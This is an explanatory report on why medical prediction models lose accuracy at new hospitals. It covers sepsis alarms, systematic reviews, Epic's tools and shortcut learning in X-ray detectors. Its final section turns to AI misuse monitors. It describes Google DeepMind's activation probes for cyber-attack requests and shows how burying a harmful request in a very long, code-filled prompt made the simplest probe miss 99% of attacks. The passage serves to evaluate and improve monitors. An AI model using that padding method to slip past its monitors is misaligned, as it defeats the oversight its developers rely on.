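Some of these comparisons identify a cause. Kamran and colleagues kept the model and patients the same and changed only which scores counted, so that change must explain the drop from 0.87 to 0.62. The same reasoning applies when Dutta and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis, and when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's model on the same encounters.

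Comparing hospitals is harder because they differ in many ways at once. Hospital A in the Lyons study may have more cancer patients than Hospital C, but its doctors may also order antibiotics earlier, its laboratory may be slower and its records of when sepsis began may be less accurate. Any of these could lower the AUROC. There are only nine hospitals, and cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis are likely to occur together, so no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effects of these differences.

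A useful next step would be to test the model separately on patients with and without cancer at each hospital. If it ranks cancer patients poorly everywhere and other patients well everywhere, the number of cancer patients could explain much of the difference between A and C. If it does badly at A even for patients without cancer, the cause is probably something else, perhaps how A treats patients or records their care. The first result would not prove that cancer itself is the problem, because cancer patients also differ from others in age, treatment and length of stay.

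Tests of accuracy also can't establish whether an alarm helps patients. To find out, researchers at MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of Epic's early warning system in their emergency department, published in 2022, before Epic released version 2. They reported that patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff had access to the system. This is surprising because the model's early scores at Michigan were no better than guessing. The warnings at MetroHealth also went to pharmacists, who may have speeded up treatment that doctors had already decided on. An alarm can help in that way without giving doctors new information, and a hospital that installed the same model without involving its pharmacists might not get the same benefit.

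## How much accuracy changes at new sites, according to systematic reviews

Sepsis alarms might be an unusually bad case. In systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets fixed criteria, most other medical models lost some accuracy at new hospitals. The average loss was modest, but results varied so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

### The average loss in intensive care

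*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) collected 572 studies of machine learning models that predict when an intensive care patient will get worse. More than half of the models predicted death, and most of the others predicted sepsis or organ failure. Only 84 studies (15%) included a test at a hospital that had not supplied data for developing the model.

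Of those 84 studies, 82 reported AUROCs. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.027 to 0.052. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05.

If half of the models lost more than 0.05, the median loss must be close to 0.05, higher than the reported average. This is probably because the reviewers' statistical method gives small studies less weight and limits the influence of extreme results.

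Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe the average loss as a relative decrease of 7 to 23%. They don't print a formula, but their figures fit one that measures AUROC from 0.5, the score for random guessing:

relative loss = (internal AUROC − external AUROC) / (internal AUROC − 0.5)

*Clinical and demographic predictors of the need for pharmacotherapy in neonatal abstinence*, a study of newborns with drug withdrawal, uses this formula to describe a fall from 0.68 to 0.65 as a loss of about 17%. If a typical intensive care model has an AUROC of 0.85 internally and 0.813 externally, it loses 0.037 of its 0.35 advantage over guessing, or 11%. The same drop would be 7% for a model that started at 1 and 23% for one that started at 0.66. The largest drop in the review, 0.391, is a loss of at least 78% by this measure, because no model can start more than 0.5 above guessing.

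Without subtracting 0.5, the fall from 0.85 to 0.813 would be only 4%. A "percentage drop in AUROC" reported in a paper may be calculated either way.

### Epic's tools and Epic's figures

In a review published in March 2026, Patel and colleagues examined whether prediction tools from a single vendor, Epic, perform as advertised. They found 22 studies that tested the tools on hospitals' own patients, and pooled the results for the five tools with more than one study.

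| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 99.7% |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 94% |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 99% |

Two tools performed about as well as Epic reported. One was the deterioration tool, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death. The other predicts death in intensive care and had an AUROC of 0.89, against Epic's 0.90, although only one study tested it.

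Even the deterioration tool's accuracy varied a lot between sites. Its AUROC was 0.63 in a study of 500 covid-19 patients and 0.85 at one of seven Yale New Haven hospitals. An unweighted prediction interval from all 15 results runs from about 0.66 to 0.91, so a hospital that installs the tool might get an AUROC much higher or lower than the advertised 0.80.

The pooled values also depend on which patients the studies included. The end-of-life tool had an AUROC of 0.82 among 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of about 1,000 cancer patients each. When results differ this much, a random-effects meta-analysis gives each study nearly equal weight, so the small cancer studies pulled the average down to 0.76. For a hospital that wants to use the tool on older patients in general, 0.82 is probably the better estimate, though it is still well below Epic's 0.89.

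The readmission tool has a similar problem, scoring 0.72 to 0.76 at three Duke hospitals, in line with Epic's figure, but 0.51 among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. For sepsis, nine of the 11 results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan. One Michigan study calculated the AUROC in three ways, and the reviewers used the middle result, 0.62.

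Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The company pointed to the four-system test of its current sepsis model, and said the review's advice to validate and customise models locally matched its own guidance. This is a good answer for hospitals that have upgraded their sepsis alarm, since version 2 did much better, but many were still using version 1 in 2025. A better sepsis model also doesn't explain why the end-of-life tool fell short.

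### Kidney injury

*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury in the intensive care unit* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies, 14 of which had tested a model on outside data. It reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

The review's table shows a wider range of results. Eleven studies report one internal and at least one external AUROC for the same prediction. Some cover several hospitals, outcomes or time windows, so there are 15 comparisons in total.

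| Change in AUROC on outside data | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Loss of more than 0.10 | 3 |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Loss of less than 0.05 | 5 |
| Gain | 4 |

Only three of the 15 fall in the range that the review calls typical. The median is a loss of 0.033, close to the average for intensive care models in general. But the two reviews overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered separate studies. One kidney model improved from 0.81 to 0.95 on outside data, a gain of exactly 0.14, which is probably also the largest gain that Rockenschaub and colleagues found.

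Rockenschaub and colleagues take a gain that large as a sign that the two groups of patients differ too much for a fair comparison, not as evidence that the model became better at judging patients. They recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data alone to estimate the best AUROC possible there.

### Twenty-five covid-19 models at one hospital

In most reviews, each model is tested on different patients. In *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, Maestre-Muñiz, Arias and Lucendo (2022) tested 25 models on the same 444 patients, who had arrived at their hospital in Tomelloso, Spain, with severe covid-19 between February and May 2020. They had found 71 published models for predicting death from covid-19 but had the data to run only 25.

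All 25 models performed worse than they had in their developers' data. Developers had reported an AUROC above 0.9 for 31 of the 71 published models, but the highest in Tomelloso was 0.806. That score came from only 84 patients and has a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.90. The text of the paper gives 0.654 as the lowest score, although its table lists 0.636 and 0.562.

Eleven of the original papers had included an external test, usually in the same city or country, and reported AUROCs similar to those in the development data. Three of those models, from teams led by Weng, Xiao and Liang, were among the 25.

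| Model | Development data | Developers' external test | Tomelloso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.670 |
| Xiao | 0.943 | 0.826 | 0.562 |
| Liang | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.795 |

So a developer's external test at a neighbouring hospital was a poor guide to performance in Spain. But the Spanish test was also hard. Every patient already had severe disease, so they were probably more alike than the patients in many of the original studies. The researchers also altered some variables to fit their records, and Xiao's team had designed its score to predict severe disease rather than death.

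Maestre-Muñiz and colleagues suggest using each model only in the setting it came from, but one small hospital's results can't support such a general rule. Their review also includes a possible exception. A model from Tongji Hospital in China had an AUROC of 0.961 there and 0.963 among 103 patients in Bangladesh, although the reviewers consider that study prone to bias.

### Medical imaging

*Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology, of which 77 allowed a comparison between internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average. The changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the loss was 10% or less in 78% of the studies. A 6% fall would take an AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.85. The 6% average isn't directly comparable with the intensive care average, because the radiology studies used several measures, including accuracy and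 how well a program's outline of an organ or tumour overlaps with an expert's.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 algorithms. More than 80% did worse on outside images, and 24% did substantially worse, according to Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) defines "substantially" here as a drop of at least 0.10.

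Two reviews of other conditions also found wide variation. In *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, some models lost more than 0.10 on outside data while others gained up to 0.04. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 0.92 in studies with only an internal test and 0.90 in those with an external one. However, the prediction interval for an external test runs from 0.32 to 0.99, so a model at a new hospital might detect nearly every case of lupus or miss about two thirds of them.

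### Which models get an outside test

These averages cover only models that someone chose to test externally, and 488 of the 572 intensive care studies had no external test. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that developers who run external tests may have designed their models to generalise, in which case the untested models could lose more accuracy. They saw no obvious sign of publication bias, but a developer who gets a bad external result can leave it out of the paper, and a review would then count the model as untested.

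Patel and colleagues have the same concern about the Epic studies. They also excluded conference abstracts and papers without an AUROC, which may have removed some poor results.

Researchers also test some models far more than others. Ban, Abel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* that most rules for predicting cardiovascular disease have never had an external test, while a few have had many. A large number of validation studies may therefore provide evidence about only a few popular models.

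Another bias works in the opposite direction, making the loss look larger than it is. When a paper compared several algorithms, the intensive care review recorded the one with the best internal result, which was probably due partly to luck. Suppose that five algorithms all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and that each internal estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. The best of the five will score about 0.823 on average, and will then seem to lose 0.023 at a new hospital that is no different from the old one. The real effect is smaller, because the errors in the estimates tend to be correlated when algorithms are tested on the same patients. Still, it could account for part of an average loss of only 0.037. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the one from selective testing.

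### Dependence on two databases

Much of the intensive care evidence comes from two public US databases: MIMIC, which contains records from a single hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covers many hospitals. Of the 84 studies with an external test, 70 used at least one of these databases and 36 used no other data. Researchers often develop a model on one and test it on the other.

The average loss of 0.037 therefore largely reflects moves between these two databases, and is much weaker evidence about a move to a hospital in Germany or India. Only 14 studies used neither database, too few for the reviewers to tell whether the loss was different elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found the same pattern among models for sepsis patients. Of its 75 studies, 27 had an external test, and only three used prospective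 data, collected by following patients forward in time.

Readily available datasets can also make for easy tests. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that one external dataset in the review by Yu and colleagues, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, contained very straightforward cases.

### What AUROC leaves out

Reviewers pool AUROCs because nearly every paper reports one, but a small drop in AUROC can accompany a serious failure. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis, in which the entries' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. The competition also used a utility score that rewarded warnings given between 12 hours before sepsis began and three hours after. The predictions at the new hospital scored worse on this measure than making no predictions.

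A model with a fixed threshold can also raise more false alarms on new patients. A review by Suleman and colleagues describes a program that looks for neck fractures on CT scans. On older trauma patients, its sensitivity stayed about the same, at 86%, but its false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without a fracture. The study included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so chance may explain some of the increase. The review is also weak, because it covers only six studies and its table mislabels a model for scans of the upper throat as a prostate cancer detector.

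Epic's end-of-life tool shows the same problem in larger groups. At a threshold of 45, it flagged 23% of the older adults who died within the prediction period and 2% of those who did not. In a study of people with metastatic cancer, the same threshold flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who did not. A hospital could not have worked out these error rates from the two AUROCs, 0.82 and 0.73.

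Calibration results are even harder to find. Patel and colleagues could not include them because most of the Epic studies didn't report any. Shi and colleagues say that kidney studies seldom reported calibration, although their table lists 26 of the 47 as reporting it. The table doesn't give the results or show whether they came from outside data. The missing results matter because calibration can vary far more between hospitals than ranking does, as it did for the covid-19 model tested in 16 countries.

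## Controlled experiments that trace failures at new sites to their causes

Hospitals differ in many ways, but an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. If a detector's output jumps after someone pastes a different marker into the corner of an X-ray, the marker caused the jump, because nothing else in the image changed. Researchers can also do this with training data, by altering how common a disease is in each hospital's data, retraining the same network, and comparing the results.

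### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether deep learning models for radiology work on images from hospitals they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, and both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

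| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network's score fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at the NIH. Both also did slightly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so chance could explain those drops.

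The network trained on both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images (bottom row), far higher than on the images from either system alone. This is because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, would have given an AUROC of 0.861. Within each system, the combined network was no better than the network trained on that system alone.

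In Indiana, the combined network had the highest AUROC of the three, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. But its internal result overstated how well it would perform in Indiana. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised false alarms on 29% of the other images in the pooled test and on 77% in Indiana. Even these figures are favorable to the network, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test set.

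### How easily a network can name the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it identified the source of 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 96% of Indiana's.

Some of the clues were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, which look different at different hospitals. But cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that the other clues come from subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

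Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the risk either. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers later looked through the images by hand and discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

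### Changing only the prevalence

None of this proves that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a clue, because the three hospital systems also differed in their patients and labels. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may partly explain why its pneumonia rate was so high.

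Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5% and the rates for men and women equal.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on the two systems | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
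| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUROC rose and the AUROC in Indiana fell. The labels, scanners and network were the same in every row, so the imbalance must have caused the internal improvement. A score based only on the hospital would have had an AUROC of 0.76 in the top and bottom rows.

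It is less certain that the imbalance made the network worse elsewhere. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 0.55 to 0.73 for the top row and from 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced row. The estimates do decrease in both directions from the balanced row, as one would expect if the network had learned to recognize the hospital at the expense of learning signs of pneumonia in the lungs. A few hundred pneumonia cases from the outside hospital would make the experiment more convincing.

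### Covid-19 detectors and the markers on the film

In 2020, several teams announced networks that could detect covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of the teams had taken their covid-19 images from one collection and their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections would then identify covid-19 perfectly. Joseph Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

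The researchers rebuilt a dataset of this kind with 408 covid-19 images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, they made a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 covid-19 images and 96,270 negative ones. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

DeGrave and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 when they tested the networks on held-out images from the same dataset each was trained on. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost 60%.

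The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer because the covid-19 images and the negative ones came from the same region and the same research team had published both. But the covid-19 images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from only one, and the two sets covered different periods.

They also tested other explanations for the drop. Smaller and simpler networks, which might have been less likely to learn shortcuts, showed the same drop. The covid-19 images from journal articles might also have shown more obvious disease than those from Spain, where a laboratory test determined the label. To check this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19, but the drop remained.

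To find out what the networks were using, the researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output, compared with a set of reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, left and right markers, and arrows added for publication.

They then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of covid-19, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class, so the network had changed something they relied on. Because it had changed several things at once, this didn't show which of them mattered.

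Finally, the researchers edited single features by hand. In one example, they swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimated probability that the negative patient had covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect on that estimate. For the positive X-ray, none of the random swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap, although the detector's estimated probability of covid-19 remained close to 100% after the markers were swapped.

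Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate, from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1 in 100. Most thresholds would still have classed the patient as negative. These edits show that the markers and the position of the body affected the output, but not how much of the AUROC of 0.99 depended on each.

Later results suggest that 0.99 was never realistic. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a covid-19 detector on patients from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients and 0.67 on a second, generally more recent group from the same institution.

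### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

A shortcut only causes a drop at a new hospital if it stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If more men than women have covid-19 everywhere, a detector can improve its score at any hospital by recognising men. Differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. Some of the networks' scores of 0.70 to 0.76 on outside data may therefore have come from shortcuts too. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence, although they did not measure the share directly.

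Zech and colleagues describe a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. A detector that relies on tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who matter most. An external test on ordinary hospital data would not reveal this. The tester would have to check patients without tubes separately.

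Another way to test a suspected cue is to train a model not to rely on it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia detector to discourage it from using the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. This detector did better at an outside hospital than one trained normally, which suggests that relying on the direction had contributed to the normal detector's drop in performance there.

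Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they train a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the covid-19 images in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

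One of those three was BIMCV, the source of the covid-19 images in the Spanish dataset. This doesn't necessarily contradict DeGrave and colleagues, who had combined BIMCV with negative images from elsewhere. Adding negative cases from another source can turn a good collection of positive cases into a bad dataset. The networks also detect only the cues their makers thought of, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought to look for images with black and white reversed.

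### Holding out whole hospitals

Machine learning researchers have standardized external testing through benchmarks. A benchmark supplies data from several sources, keeps at least one source out of training, and scores each method on the held-out source. In *WILDS*, the sources include hospitals, countries and wildlife cameras.

Its hospital dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Half of the images show a breast cancer tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A standard network classified 93.2% of images correctly at the hospitals it was trained on, and 70.3% at a hospital it had never seen. Earlier research suggests that such images differ between hospitals mainly in how laboratories stain the tissue.

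As with the heart failure notes from two hospitals, the new images might simply be harder. To check, a researcher can keep the test images fixed and change only the training data. *WILDS* did this with photographs of cells, from which a network had to identify the genetic treatment the cells had received. A network trained on old laboratory batches was right 29.9% of the time on new ones. Replacing some of the training images with images from the new batches, without increasing the total, raised accuracy on those batches to 39.8%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 9.9 points. The usual comparison, between held-out images from the old batches and images from the new ones, would have put the loss at only 6 points.

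The published figures for Camelyon17 come from the usual comparison, so they don't rule out that the new hospital's images were harder. Later work makes this unlikely. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) started from much larger networks pretrained on ordinary pictures and classified more than 95% of that hospital's images correctly.

This kind of experiment sometimes shows that a shift did not cause the failure. *WILDS* examines a model that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. The model did much worse for some racial groups and locations than others. Training it specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so a mismatch between training and test data was not the cause. The researchers suspect that biased policing had made the records for those groups noisier.

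The drops in *WILDS* are also larger than a developer should expect on average, because *WILDS* selected datasets with large drops. It excluded several others, including product reviews from new categories and later years, where accuracy often fell only modestly.

### Special training methods and the choice of model

A developer with data from several hospitals can label each image with its hospital and train the network to ignore the differences between hospitals. *WILDS* tested three methods based on this idea. CORAL penalises a network if its features have different averages and correlations at different hospitals. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital. Group DRO gives the most weight to whichever training hospital has the highest error.

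None of them helped on Camelyon17. Accuracy at the new hospital was 59.5% with CORAL, 64.2% with IRM and 68.4% with Group DRO, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. Results varied by six to eight points between runs of the same method, so IRM and Group DRO may be no worse than ordinary training. The only clear success in the benchmark was a classifier of toxic comments. Group DRO raised its lowest accuracy on any demographic group from 56% to 70%, but its training data included every group.

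Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced a collection of tests called DomainBed. In one test, a network learns to recognise objects in some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on another style. When they gave every method the same amount of tuning and used the same rule to choose the final model, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the special methods.

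The rule for choosing the final model matters because training produces many candidates. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs of ordinary training. A researcher who trained ten copies and reported the one that did best there could expect to report about 80% accuracy instead of the average 70%, without having improved the method. That copy might be better at that hospital, but the researcher used the hospital's labels to find it, so the hospital is no longer a new source, and the copy might be no better than average at the next one.

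To avoid this, *WILDS* selects models using images from a hospital that appears in neither the training data nor the final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that selecting on held-out data from the training sources worked better in their tests, whereas in *WILDS* a separate source worked as well or better. One possible reason is that their benchmark, DomainBed, has only a few sources, which can be very different from one another. Performance on cartoons, for example, may be a poor guide to which method works best on photographs.

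The same problem can affect a whole field. Researchers have been reporting results on the same Camelyon17 test hospital for years, and methods that do badly there are less likely to be published. Part of the improvement from 70% to over 95% may come from this selection, although it could hardly explain all of it.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten models pretrained on large collections of tissue images and found that all ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and by a small margin. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, they tended to confuse images from the same centre. Pretraining can therefore raise accuracy at a new hospital while still allowing a classifier to use the hospital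 as a shortcut. A developer who trains a detector on top of such a model, with most of the cancer cases from one centre, could repeat the problem Zech and colleagues found in 2018.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers usually compare models on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the best model on familiar data is often also the best on new data. They tested a wide range of models on pairs of datasets, such as satellite images from earlier and later years, or animals photographed by old and new wildlife cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often fell close to a straight line. This held across different types of network, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

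The line is straight only after a change of scale. An improvement from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while one from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% to allow for this. It converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution falls, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The relation is then

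Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

where *a* and *b* are the same for every model but differ from one pair of datasets to another.

Even with a perfect line, a developer can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. For example, *b* could be 1 at two new hospitals, while *a* is −0.5 at the first and −1.2 at the second.

| Accuracy on familiar data | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
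|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 53% |
| 95% | 87% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 87% |

The models rank in the same order at all three places, so the best model on familiar data is also the best at both hospitals. But a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data loses 8 points at the first hospital and 28 at the second, and a developer can't tell from the familiar data which hospital will have the larger drop. A developer can find *a* and *b* directly by testing several models on labelled cases from the new hospital. Some methods instead try to estimate the line from how often models disagree on unlabelled cases.

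Miller and colleagues found only a weak linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data for Camelyon17 and some sets of artificially corrupted pictures. On Camelyon17, networks with similar accuracy at the old hospitals can differ greatly in accuracy at the new one, as expected from underspecification.

Networks with better internal scores can even do worse at a new site. Across the five artificial datasets of Zech and colleagues, the correlation between the AUROC on the two training hospital systems and the AUROC in Indiana is −0.96. This correlation rests on only five networks, each with its own internal test set, and the Indiana figures are imprecise. A reversal can occur because a network that relies more on which hospital an image came from gets a better internal score, but that reliance is useless or harmful elsewhere.

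Models that do better on familiar data can also do better on a new test set overall, yet do worse on some groups of cases within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set. A developer who chooses the model with the best internal score may therefore improve average performance at a new site while worsening it on many of the cases there.

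## Misuse and harmful-content monitors on new datasets and live traffic

An AI company can test a monitor on a product, a kind of prompt or a range of prompt lengths that it held out from training. Google DeepMind did all three when it tested its probes for cyber-attack requests. Most of the probes missed roughly a tenth of the attacks in short prompts, but the simplest probe missed 99% of similar requests when they were placed in very long prompts full of code.

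### Two ways to build a monitor

One kind of monitor is a language model that classifies an exchange. It can be a general-purpose model prompted to do this or a guard model trained specifically for it. The other kind is the activation probe. The simplest version, the mean-pooled linear probe, gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ = *w*·*x*ⱼ and averages the scores over the prompt.

A probe needs much less computation than a separate monitor model because it reuses internal states that the subject model has already computed to answer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a monitor with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a probe on a subject model of the same size needs about 16,000.

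### What Google DeepMind held out

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used different mixtures of prompts for training, for setting the threshold and for testing.

| Type of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Traffic from one product | Traffic from another, no coding | Traffic from another, only coding |
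| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless and malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmless and malicious | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

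The harmless security questions are there because they closely resemble attacks. For example, a student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a monitor that reacts to hacking vocabulary would flag the question.

The last row shows the hardest test. The researchers made the harmless long prompts by surrounding users' coding requests with related code from public repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

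### Results on short and long prompts

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
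| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first two probes raised almost no false alarms on long prompts, so a company that reviewed only its alarms would have seen nothing wrong. But an attacker could have hidden a request from these probes by pasting a lot of code around it.

Monitors that read the text can also miss long attacks. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, missed more than half of them. The two larger models did much better, and newer models may do better still.

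Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It missed a smaller share of the long attacks than of the short ones, which is odd if long prompts are harder. One possible reason is that the harmful requests in the long prompts, which came from a separate collection, were more blatant. The number of long attacks in the test is also unclear. The percentages fit 231, of which the mean probe missed 229 and the rolling-window probe seven, but the paper's appendices give 1,718 in one place and 436 in another. Even with 231, the gap between these two probes is too large to be due to chance.

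There are better reasons to treat the 3.0% with some caution. The researchers chose this probe after seeing the test results, so the long prompts were no longer entirely new to them. The long prompts were also all code, and a long legal document or an AI agent's log might produce different scores.

### How a long prompt hides a harmful passage

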